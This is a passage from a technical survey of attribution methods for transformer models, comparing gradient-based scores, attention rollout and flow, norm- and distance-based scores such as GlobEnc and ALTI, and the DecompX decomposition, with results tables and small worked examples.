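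$$\sum_k R(x_k)=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\sum_k R(y_k)$$

If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, only about 0.001 per cent of the total remains. The individual scores may still be large, but they almost cancel.

The second place is attention, where a head multiplies values by weights that also depend on the tokens. Gradient × input therefore counts some of the effect twice, as with $x_1x_2$. Under simplifying assumptions, Ali and colleagues find that the error depends on the covariance between the tokens' raw attention scores and their vectors.

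Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants when computing the gradient. Contribution vectors rely on the same two assumptions. To test the remedy on text, they started with a sequence of unknown-word tokens and restored the real tokens in order of their scores. The area under the curve of the correct class's probability should be high. In a second test, they removed tokens in order of increasing absolute score and measured the squared change in the logits, which should be low.

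| Score | SST-2, restoring | IMDB, restoring | SST-2, removing | IMDB, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Most of the gain came from changing the normalisation. The version with both changes did best in both tests on all nine datasets, which also included images and molecules. Its scores added up to almost exactly the model's output, with small errors that Ali and colleagues attribute to biases. For ordinary gradient × input on handwritten digits, the sum of the scores was almost anticorrelated with the output.

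The experiment shows that a signed sum becomes more useful when its terms come closer to being real shares of the output. It doesn't compare ways of reducing a vector to a single number, because all of these scores are signed sums.

### Experiments that compare the reductions

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the mean with the L2 norm for three gradient methods. They trained BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a recurrent network) on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and classifying the sentiment of tweets. The table gives each method's average for BERT over five properties, each scaled from 0 to 1. Guided backpropagation passes only non-negative gradients backwards through the activation functions.

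| Method | e-SNLI, mean / L2 | Film reviews, mean / L2 | Tweets, mean / L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.772 / 0.781 | 0.671 / 0.687 | 0.707 / 0.696 |
| Gradient × input | 0.364 / 0.796 | 0.432 / 0.676 | 0.307 / 0.754 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.468 / 0.782 | 0.236 / 0.676 | 0.287 / 0.685 |

On film reviews, the mean did worse than the random baseline, which scored 0.517, for two of the methods. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many values smooths out their differences. But dividing by the number of coordinates can't change a ranking, so if smoothing is the cause, it must come from positive and negative entries cancelling. The plain gradient's mean does almost as well as its norm, which would make sense if its entries were made positive before averaging while the other two methods' entries kept their signs.

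Ferrando and colleagues, whose mean uses absolute values, found much smaller differences. For gradient × input and integrated gradients in BERT, the comprehensiveness scores of their L2 and mean versions never differed by more than 0.035. The choice between two unsigned reductions seems to matter much less than whether the signs are kept.

Atanasova and colleagues' averages combine faithfulness with four other properties, including agreement with words that people marked, consistency between models, and consistency between texts. In most of these tests, a method doesn't score higher for separating evidence for a label from evidence against it. The exception is a test of how well the differences between a token's scores for different classes predict the model's confidence. On that test, the mean version of gradient × input did better for the convolutional network.

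#### Finding a planted shortcut

A cleaner test requires knowing in advance which tokens the model uses. For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) therefore added examples containing invented tokens to three datasets (SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity), making each 20 per cent larger. In the simplest case, one token determined the label. In another, that token determined the label only if a second invented token was also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determined the label.

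The trained models scored at least 99.7 per cent on test texts in which the shortcut alone determined the label, while models trained on the original data scored at the chance level of 50 per cent, so the shortcut tokens must have driven the predictions. Precision is the share of these tokens that a method ranks in the top position for a single-token shortcut, or in the top two positions for the others. The table gives the average and range over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, starting from logits.

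| Score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.35 (0.20–0.60) |
| Gradient × input, signed sum | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, signed sum, best baseline | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) | 0.88 (0.67–1.00) |

The best baseline was a text of mask tokens for BERT and zero vectors for the LSTM. For BERT, the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient gave the same results and found nearly every shortcut. For the LSTM, the signed sums did better. Modarressi and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that no reduction is consistently better than the others. That is true when the two models are taken together, since the mean beat the norms for the LSTM on single-token shortcuts in the toxicity data. For BERT alone, however, the norms won all nine comparisons with the mean.

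These results seem to contradict the argument for signed sums. One reason is that the test measures how well a method finds the tokens the model depends on, and a norm can identify those tokens well if the model is very sensitive to them. Signed rankings can also miss one token of a two-token shortcut if that token counts against the label, because they place it at the bottom. But this can't explain BERT's precision of 0.29 for single-token shortcuts on SST-2, where gradient × input should have ranked the deciding token first.

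Layer normalisation may be responsible. BERT normalises the embeddings before they enter its first layer. If one takes gradients with respect to the vectors that enter this normalisation, Ali and colleagues' formula makes each token's signed sum almost zero, so the ranking depends on tiny remainders. The plain gradient's coordinates also sum to zero, because adding the same number to every coordinate of a vector before normalisation doesn't change the output.

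Bastings and colleagues' results for BERT fit this explanation well. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine cases, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. Moving a vector along a straight line from zero changes only its length, which normalisation removes. The gradient therefore keeps the same direction along the whole line, and both methods rank the tokens identically. Nearly all of the change in output happens too close to zero for the steps to capture, so completeness fails in practice. With a mask token's vector as the baseline, the vector's direction changes along the line as well as its length, and precision was higher. The LSTM's better results for signed sums also fit the explanation, because a standard LSTM has no layer normalisation.

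Atanasova and colleagues also found that the mean was worse than the norm for gradient × input in their convolutional and recurrent networks, so normalisation can't explain everything. Bastings and colleagues tested only one training run per model, and their shortcuts were artificial. The reduction still matters in practice. Bastings and colleagues attribute another group's accuracy of 12 to 13 per cent in finding single-token shortcuts to its use of means.

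Completeness also doesn't guarantee a faithful ranking. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) masked the tokens that a method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its performance fell. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients did best on IMDB and on a sentence-inference task, but worst on all the bAbI tasks, which are artificial reading exercises. The shares that integrated gradients assigns add up correctly for one path from one baseline, which may not be the comparison that matters for the task.

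Research on large language models still uses several reductions. *ABLE* (2026) takes the signed sum of gradient × input for each token and each answer option, which keeps support for one option separate from support for another. *Jacobian Scopes* uses the L2 norm of a gradient. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes a baseline that takes the L1 norm of each token's gradient and sums these norms over a source passage, so tokens with opposite effects can't cancel.

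## Combining scores across layers

Norm scores and distance scores each describe a single layer, so explaining a prediction in terms of the input words requires combining scores across layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to do this using only attention weights.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout treats the model as a graph. Every position in every layer is a node, and the attention weight between two positions is the share of information that passes along the edge between them. The weight of a path is the product of the shares along it. A token's score is the sum of the weights of all paths from that token to the final position.

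Matrix multiplication computes this sum. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and let $I$ be the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. Then

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

Row $i$ of $R$ gives each input token's share in position $i$ of the last layer. For a BERT classifier, the explanation is the row of the classification token. An invented example with two positions and two layers gives

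$$\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.52&0.48\\0.24&0.76\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, the first position gives 80 per cent of its attention to the second, which is halved to 0.4. The first token reaches the first position by two paths, with weights 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which add up to 0.52. Raw attention in the second layer would rank the second token far ahead, but rollout puts the first slightly ahead.

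Abnar and Zuidema derive the formula by writing a layer as $V_{l+1}=(A+I)V_l$, where $V_l$ holds the vectors entering layer $l$. If a model worked this way, the rollout score $R_{i,k}$ would equal, up to a constant factor, the coefficient of input vector $k$ in the final vector at position $i$. Real layers also multiply vectors by value and output matrices, normalise them and pass them through a feed-forward network, and rollout ignores all of these steps.

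Rollout's half-and-half split also fits BERT poorly. Measured by Kobayashi and colleagues' norms, other positions supplied less than a fifth of a new vector. Over twelve layers, rollout's residual connections alone preserve $0.5^{12}$ of a word's own contribution, or about 0.02 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent using the measured ratio.

### Attention flow and the first tests

The second method, attention flow, treats the same shares as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow that can pass between a token and the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first token's two paths to the first position carry 0.6 and 0.1, for a flow of 0.7, and the second token's carry 0.2 and 0.4, for a flow of 0.6. The flows don't add up to 1 because each is calculated separately, with the whole network's capacity available. In larger networks,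 paths can share pipes, so computing the flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm instead of a simple sum. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length for flow and with the square for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments because the method was too slow.

For their main test, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb of a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the correct answer's probability. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow through all six layers, compared with 0.29 for attention weights in the last layer. But attention weights in the first layer reached 0.69, so rollout was hardly better than using the one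 layer whose positions still correspond closely to words.

Results on a sentiment model were much weaker. When scores for DistilBERT on SST-2 were compared with gradients, rollout reached 0.13 and flow 0.14 in the last layer, against 0.09 for attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema also warn against applying either method unchanged to models that generate text from left to right. Every later position can see the early tokens, so more paths lead to them regardless of the text's content.

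### Norms and distances in place of attention weights

Rollout can multiply any table of token-to-token scores. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) fills the tables with norm scores. Each entry is the length of the vector that one position contributes to another, measured at the end of the layer, after both residual connections and both normalisations. The method leaves out the feed-forward network's output, except for its effect on the standard deviation in the second normalisation. It needs no half-and-half rule, because a token's own contribution vector already includes what the residual connection carries. Like GlobEnc, ALTI keeps rollout's multiplication and changes only the scores, using its distance shares.

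Modarressi and colleagues tested GlobEnc by adding one component at a time. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and on HateXplain (detecting hate speech), then compared the token ranking from each version of GlobEnc with a gradient-based one. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Scores that rollout multiplies | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
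|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, residual share from GlobEnc | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms of the attention output | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, residual fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, with the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, with residual and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
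| Norms, with residual and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row is attention rollout in its original form, and on SST-2 its ranking tends to be the reverse of the gradient ranking. Replacing the fixed half with a measured share greatly improves both kinds of score. Multiplying the layers also helps. On SST-2, GlobEnc's norms reached 0.77 when combined through all twelve layers, but only 0.41 in the best single layer.

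The drop after the first normalisation is surprising, because that version describes the attention block more completely than the one before it. Modarressi and colleagues also found that norms from this point agreed less with gradients in single layers, so multiplying across layers does not cause the drop. They suggest that the learned scales of the two normalisations are responsible. Each scale has a few outlier entries, and the two sets are strongly negatively correlated, so one normalisation tends to shrink the coordinates that the other enlarges. Norms measured between the two therefore include some coordinates at an inflated size.

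Suppose the first scale is (10, 1) and the second is (0.1, 1), and ignore the subtraction of means. Two tokens contribute (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 2).

| Token | Before | After the first scale | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0.2), length 1.02 | (10, 0.2), length 10.0 | (1, 0.2), length 1.02 |
| Second | (0.2, 2), length 2.01 | (2, 2), length 2.83 | (0.2, 2), length 2.01 |

The second token's vector is longer before and after, but much shorter in between. This explanation fits the general problem that a vector's length depends on the scale of its coordinates. However, Modarressi and colleagues present it as speculation and didn't test it by changing the scales. The second normalisation made almost no difference to ALTI, perhaps because L1 distance is less sensitive to a few large coordinates.

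#### The yardstick was also a norm

The gradient ranking in this experiment was the L2 norm of gradient × input for the correct class. Like GlobEnc, it discards signs, so comparing the two can't expose GlobEnc's failure to distinguish words that supported the label from words that counted against it. The correlation of 0.77 means that the two unsigned rankings largely agree, but this doesn't show that either is faithful.

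Erasure tests show a smaller effect. The norms in Ferrando and colleagues' ablation include the first normalisation, so they correspond to the row with −0.21. In BERT, GlobEnc's comprehensiveness was only 0.04 higher than that of these norms on SST-2, and slightly lower on verb agreement. In RoBERTa, it was also lower on SST-2, at 0.161 against 0.168. The two papers may have implemented the norms differently. Even so, a change that moved the correlation with gradients by almost 1 made only a small and inconsistent difference to the erasure results. Switching to ALTI's distance scores made a much larger difference.

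### Translation models

The encoder of a translation model reads the source sentence, and the decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer has two attention blocks. Self-attention draws on the tokens written so far (the target prefix), and cross-attention draws on the encoder's output. Rollout has no single table for such a layer. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) built one for ALTI+, their extension of ALTI, in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*.

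ALTI+ first computes distance shares for the cross-attention block. One of the vectors entering that block is the residual, which carries the result of self-attention. Its share therefore belongs to the target prefix, and ALTI+ divides it among the prefix tokens according to their shares in the self-attention block. For example, if the encoder's vectors receive 0.7 and the residual 0.3, and the self-attention shares are 90 per cent for one earlier token and 10 per cent for another, those two tokens receive 0.27 and 0.03.

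The encoder's vectors are themselves mixtures of source words, so ALTI+ multiplies their shares by the encoder's own rollout, $C^{\text{enc}}$. The source scores then build up from one decoder layer to the next:

$$R^{l}_{\text{source}}=C^{l}_{\text{prefix}}\,R^{l-1}_{\text{source}}+C^{l}_{\text{cross}}\,C^{\text{enc}}$$

The first term is what the decoder's vectors already took from the source in lower layers, and the second is what this layer adds directly. The shares still total 1, so the method can compare how much a prediction depended on the source and on the target prefix.

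Ferrando and colleagues compared cross-attention scores from the fifth layer of a German–English model with human word alignments. The alignment error rate was 38.8 with their distance scores, 41.4 with norms and 47.7 with attention weights. This supports the local score but doesn't test multiplying scores across layers, because the comparison uses only one layer. They also found that attention to the end-of-sentence token and the final punctuation mark lets information from the target prefix through, which agrees with the earlier finding that such tokens have short vectors.

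Across the whole encoder, a word contributed 41 per cent of its own final vector in this six-layer model and more than 47 per cent in a twelve-layer multilingual one. Both figures are far higher than the share that would reach the final vector through the residual connections if each carried a fixed half.

### When contributions cancel

Better local scores don't repair the product itself. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors of two input tokens, perpendicular to each other and of length 1. The first layer mixes them at two positions, and the second subtracts one position from the other:

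$$h_1=\tfrac12a+\tfrac12b,\qquad h_2=\tfrac12a-\tfrac12b,\qquad h_1-h_2=b$$

The output contains nothing of $a$. A transformer can do this if a residual connection keeps $h_1$ and an attention head's matrices reverse the sign of $h_2$, so that the head adds $-h_2$.

Rollout over norm shares proceeds as follows. In the first layer, the two parts of each mixture are equally long, so each token receives half of each position. In the second layer, $h_1$ and $-h_2$ both have length 0.71, so each position receives half of the output. The score of $a$ is

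$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

Token $b$ also gets one half, although the correct shares are 0 and 1.

If the second layer instead adds the two positions, the output is $h_1+h_2=a$, and now $b$ cancels out. Every length is the same as before, so rollout again gives one half to each token, even though the correct answer has reversed. Because the tables are identical in both cases, no method of combining them can distinguish the two.

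| Second layer | Output | Correct shares of $a$ and $b$ | Rollout over norm shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1-h_2$ | $b$ | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| $h_1+h_2$ | $a$ | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

Non-negative scores can't cancel, because another path can never lower a token's total. Signed scores alone don't solve this. The projection proposed by Cunningham and Muça Cirone, which measures how far each vector points along the total, is signed, but in this example every projection share is again one half, in both layers and both cases. The Euclidean distance shares are also all one half. With ALTI's L1 distance, and $a$ and $b$ as the axes, both scores in the subtracting layer are zero, so they can't be divided by their sum.

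One number per pair of positions can't record which part of a mixed vector the next layer used, so it can mislead even when nothing cancels. Suppose a position holds (3, 1), where the 3 came from "plot" and the 1 from "superb", and the next layer's value matrix keeps only the second coordinate. Everything passed on then comes from "superb". Rollout over norm shares still credits "plot" with three quarters, because the first table records how the vector was made up and the second only how much of it arrived. Carrying the two contribution vectors through the matrix separately would give the right answer, both here and when vectors cancel.

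The examples prove that rollout can fail in this way, but they don't prove that it often does. The product would be a good approximation if later layers treated all parts of a vector alike. But there is little reason to expect later layers to do so in general, because value matrices stretch some directions more than others and different heads apply different matrices.

### Why rollout becomes less specific with depth

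In attention rollout, each row of a layer's table adds up to 1, so multiplying it by the table for the layers below produces weighted averages of that lower table's rows. These averages differ less from one another than the original rows do. In the two-layer example, the first token's shares at the two positions were 0.8 and 0.1 after the first layer and 0.52 and 0.24 after the second, so the gap fell from 0.7 to 0.28.

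In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this effect in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest L1 distance between any two rows. It is 1 if at least two rows have no nonzero entries in the same columns, and 0 if all rows are the same. The values below are for rollout tables averaged over the test set.

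| Layers | Largest difference between rows (Dobrushin coefficient) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.047 |
| 11 | 0.00076 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 |

The models' accuracy stayed about the same at every depth. By 20 layers, rollout gives practically the same explanation for every position. This matters little for these models, because they average all positions before predicting. It would matter for a classifier that reads a single token, because that token's rollout row would contain hardly any information specific to it.

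The common row did depend on training, since it was close to uniform in untrained models and more uneven in trained ones. Biccari and colleagues compared it with a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values. On average, the two methods shared 50 to 78 per cent of their top six variables, depending on depth, but their rank correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues conclude that rollout is a diagnostic of how attention spreads, and decline to call it a faithful attribution of the whole model.

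The half-and-half rule causes part of the convergence, because it imposes strong mixing in every layer regardless of how much the model mixes. The large share that words kept in ALTI+'s twelve-layer encoder suggests that measured scores converge more slowly.

### Adding layers instead of multiplying them

Multiplying scores across layers can also shrink them to almost nothing. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that this often happened with rollout when they applied methods developed for text to three vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each as a token. ALTI produced nearly all-zero maps on ViT Base and did worse there than random scores, yet it was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc had the reverse pattern, with vanishing scores on EVA Large.

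Mehri and colleagues attribute ALTI's failure to the way it clips negative scores to zero. Multiplying tables whose rows each add up to 1 can't produce an all-zero row. But clipping can leave a row with only zeros, as in the cancellation example, and any path through that row then has a weight of zero, whatever the other layers contain.

Their remedy replaces the product with a sum. Let $f_l$ be the part of the model from layer $l$ onwards, $x_l$ the vectors that enter it, and $\mathcal A$ any attribution method. SkipPLUS runs the method from each layer in the second half of the model and adds up the results:

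$$\text{SkipPLUS}=\sum_{l=m}^{L-1}\mathcal A(f_l)(x_l),\qquad m=\lceil L/2\rceil$$

A variant called PLUS starts the sum at the first layer. Both SkipPLUS and PLUS improved GlobEnc, ALTI and attention-based scores in tests that removed or inserted patches in order of importance. When Mehri and colleagues tried dropping the early layers one by one, the first layer and the middle layer were the two natural starting points. SkipPLUS also improved DecompX, which carries vectors through the layers instead of multiplying scores, and this combination performed best overall. Attributions that pass through the early layers of these models are therefore noisy even without rollout.

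Skipping layers changes what a score means. An attribution that starts at layer 12 of 24 scores the vector at each patch's position. That vector may already contain information from other patches, so strictly the attribution no longer traces the decision to the input. It works as an explanation only to the extent that each position still mostly represents its own patch. Summing runs that start at different layers also counts a late layer several times, because every run that starts below it passes through it.

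A plain average of each layer's token-to-token scores relies more heavily on the same assumption, because it doesn't follow paths between layers. It avoids vanishing products and rows that converge, but not the cancellation problem. In the example with $a$ and $b$, all the norm shares are one half, so their average is too. If the shares in every layer add up to 1, an average also gives a layer that changes the vectors slightly the same influence as one that changes them a lot.

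### Recent tests

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still lists rollout as one of two methods that have become standard for transformers. In experiments, rollout now serves mostly as a baseline. For example, *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports better results than rollout and four other methods on Llama 2.

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rollout and other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They removed or restored tokens in order of importance and measured how likely the model was to give its original response. The table gives the area under each curve on MMStar, a set of visual questions, with image and text tokens ranked together. Better methods score higher on insertion and lower on deletion. AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the model, and FlashTrace follows attribution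 through the words the model generates as it reasons.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| AttnLRP | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE (the paper's own method) | 0.581 | 0.180 |

Only one of the eight methods in the full comparison did worse than rollout on deletion. In each layer, VTRACE measures how well one token's contribution lines up with the whole update at another token, sets negative values to zero, and then takes a plain average over layers. It then adds up all paths between tokens, whereas rollout's paths run between layers. A patch therefore receives credit if the model used it to write a word that later shaped the answer. VTRACE shows that a method can beat rollout on erasure tests while still using scores that can't cancel. However, it also rescales image and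 text scores by measured effects on the response, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to averaging alone.

Rollout did better in an industrial test. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a small vision transformer to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. Rollout had a deletion score of 0.211 on this model (lower is better). Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on three other types of model.

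This is weak evidence for rollout, because the comparison changes both the model and the explanation. Jia and colleagues filled the removed regions with zeros to get these scores, and the order of the model types reversed when they blurred the regions instead. RISE, which uses only the model's confidence on randomly masked images, scored about 0.1 on every type of model, much better than rollout.

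## Carrying the vectors through the whole model

DecompX, the method of Modarressi and colleagues, avoids rollout's loss of information by carrying each input token's contribution vector through the model's layers separately. In the two-layer cancellation example, the vectors $\tfrac12a$ and $-\tfrac12a$ sum to zero at the output, so DecompX correctly attributes the output entirely to $b$.

### One layer, step by step

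At each position $i$, a layer takes in $N$ contribution vectors $x_{i\leftarrow k}$, one per input token, which add up to $x_i$. It returns $N$ new vectors, which add up to the layer's output at that position. In BERT, attention comes first:

$$z_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_h\sum_j\alpha^h_{i,j}\,x_{j\leftarrow k}W^h+\omega_k b$$

$W^h$ combines the value and output matrices of head $h$, $b$ collects the biases, and $\omega_k$ is the share of $b$ that token $k$ receives. The biases can be combined into one constant vector because each head's attention weights add up to 1, so its value bias contributes the same vector to the output wherever the head attends.

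The residual connection adds $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ to $z_{i\leftarrow k}$. DecompX then splits the normalisation as Kobayashi and colleagues do, but also gives each token a share of the shift $\beta$, with new shares $\omega_k$ as for every bias. If $\tilde z_k$ is token $k$'s normalised part, the feed-forward network follows:

$$\zeta_k=\tilde z_kW_{\text{in}}+\omega_kb_{\text{in}},\qquad \text{output part}_k=(\theta\odot\zeta_k)\,W_{\text{out}}+\omega_kb_{\text{out}}$$

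The vector $\theta$ replaces the activation function with one multiplier per entry, the same for all tokens. Another residual connection and normalisation complete the layer, and the next layer starts from the resulting vectors.

| Step | What goes in for token $k$ | What comes out | What the split takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | its parts at all positions | their weighted sum at position $i$ | the attention weights, a rule for biases |
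| Residual connection | its old part and its attention part | their sum | nothing |
| Layer normalisation | its part of the sum | the part centred and rescaled | the whole vector's standard deviation, a rule for biases |
| Feed-forward network | its normalised part | its part of the network's output | the multipliers $\theta$, a rule for biases |

At every step, the parts add up to the vector the model computed, apart from rounding. Checking this sum helps find programming errors, but it doesn't show that the vector was divided correctly among the tokens. A method that assigned the whole vector to the first token would also pass.

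### The ratio rule

For one entry of the feed-forward network, let $u_k$ be token $k$'s part of the input to the activation function $f$, including its share of the bias, and let $s$ be the sum of these parts. DecompX uses the same multiplier as Kobayashi and colleagues' integrated gradients from a baseline of zero:

$$\theta=\frac{f(s)}{s},\qquad \sum_k\theta u_k=\theta s=f(s)$$

This amounts to drawing a straight line from the origin to the point given by the function's actual input and output and applying that line's slope to every token.

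Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function passes through the origin and never decreases. Without the first assumption, the ratio of output to input could become enormous near zero. The sigmoid function, for example, is about 0.5 there, so an input of 0.01 would give a multiplier of about 50. The second assumption ensures that no multiplier is negative, so every part keeps its sign. BERT's GELU does decrease over part of its negative range, which Modarressi and colleagues ignore because the values are small. The decrease would be harmless even if the values were larger, because GELU's ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

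The rule can fail with ReLU, the activation function that sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose two tokens supply +2 and −3 to a ReLU neuron. The sum is −1, so the output and $\theta$ are both 0, and neither token gets any credit. But without the second token, the output would be 2. The second token's contribution vector doesn't show that it switched the neuron off.

Shapley values would give the tokens 1 and −1, which also add up to the correct output of 0. With GELU instead of ReLU, the ratio rule gives the tokens 0.32 and −0.48. The second token's share now has the right sign, but removing it would raise the output by 2.11, more than four times the size of its share.

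The problem could matter for words that work by suppression. If "good" would activate a neuron and "not" prevents this, the decomposition includes only the little that passed through the neuron, and "not" gets no credit for preventing the activation. Modarressi and colleagues accept that different multipliers for different tokens might capture more of the function's behaviour, but they chose a single multiplier because it takes little compute and keeps the sum correct.

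### Sharing out the biases

DecompX could simply leave out the biases, but the token scores would then no longer add up to the model's logits. Its rule for sharing them, called AbsDot, uses the dot product between the bias $b$ and each token's part $z_k$ before the bias is added:

$$\omega_k=\frac{|b\cdot z_k|}{\sum_m|b\cdot z_m|}$$

Modarressi and colleagues reason that a bias should go mainly to vectors that are long and aligned with it. A rule based on the angle alone could give a large share to a vector with almost no length, such as that of a padding token. However, their rule uses an absolute value, so a vector pointing away from the bias gets as much as one pointing towards it.

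Other methods handle biases differently. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) carries all biases through the model in a separate vector that belongs to no token. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) splits each vector into the part from a chosen set of tokens and the part from everything else, then divides the bias between the two parts according to their relative sizes.

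The three-token example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Adding a bias of (1, 0) to the sum of A = (3, 3), B = (2, 0) and C = (−1.5, 0) raises the decision score by 1. The table shows how each rule divides that increase among the tokens. The shares for Hsu and colleagues' rule come from comparing absolute values entry by entry, with each token in turn as the chosen set.

| Rule | A | B | C | No token |
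|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsDot | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.23 | – |
| Oh and Schuler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The shares under Hsu and colleagues' rule add up to 1.66 because opposing vectors partly cancel inside "everything else", which makes that remainder look small. Each separate split still adds up correctly.

The model adds the same bias whatever the tokens are, so nothing in its computation favours one of these rules. The choice of rule can even change the sign of a token's contribution. With a bias of (8, 0), AbsDot would change C's contribution from −1.5 to 0.35. Modarressi and colleagues say that including the biases corrects the zero point between positive and negative scores and keeps special tokens, such as the separator, from receiving too much weight. But the zero point depends on the sharing rule, so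 a small positive or negative score means little when the biases are large. The ranking of tokens seems less sensitive to how the biases are handled, since leaving them out hardly changed DecompX's results in erasure tests.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Because DecompX freezes attention, a token gets no credit for steering it. Suppose a head can attend to two words, with values 1 and −1. A third word, the cue, supplies the query. The cue's query matches the first word's key, which gives that word a raw score of 4, while the second word's score is 0. After the softmax, the attention weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the head outputs

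$$0.982\cdot1+0.018\cdot(-1)=0.964$$

DecompX assigns 0.982 to the first word, −0.018 to the second and 0 to the cue. These shares add up exactly to the output, but the cue is responsible for the whole result. Without it, both raw scores would be 0, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would be 0.

Splitting the raw scores is possible in principle, since a dot product of two sums is a sum of dot products:

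$$q\cdot k=\sum_a\sum_b q_a\cdot k_b$$

For a text of 100 tokens, each raw score has up to 10,000 terms. Each term belongs to a pair of tokens, so another rule must divide it between them, and the softmax then combines all the scores non-linearly. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the quadratic growth in the number of terms as one reason why *DePass*, their propagation method for large language models, freezes attention. They acknowledge that the method therefore explains what attention moves but not how the queries and keys interact.

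### Other rules for the same steps

*Why bother with geometry?* (Mickus and Vázquez, 2023) distinguishes three ways of handling the activation function. The first is to leave the feed-forward network unanalysed, as *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) does, calling the network the single bottleneck that prevents a complete linear decomposition. The second, used by Oh and Schuler, is to approximate the function by a straight line around its current input. The third is to cover only activation functions with suitable mathematical properties, as Yang and colleagues' 2023 method does.

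Oh and Schuler's line is the tangent at $s$. Its slope goes to the tokens and its intercept $c$ goes to the separate bias vector:

$$f(s)=\sum_k f'(s)\,u_k+c,\qquad c=f(s)-s f'(s)$$

They describe their decomposition as exact for nearly all transformers, and the terms do add up exactly. But the same is true of the ratio rule, which often gives the tokens different amounts. For parts of 3 and −2, GELU gives an output of 0.84:

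| Rule | First token | Second token | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 2.52 | −1.68 | 0 |
| Tangent | 3.25 | −2.17 | −0.24 |

For parts of 2 and −3, the two rules disagree even about the signs. GELU slopes downward at −1, so the tangent gives the tokens −0.17 and 0.25, while the line through the origin gives them 0.32 and −0.48. With ReLU, the rules agree everywhere except at zero, because the tangent passes through the origin. Restricting the method to such functions would therefore settle which line to use, but the failure with +2 and −3 would remain.

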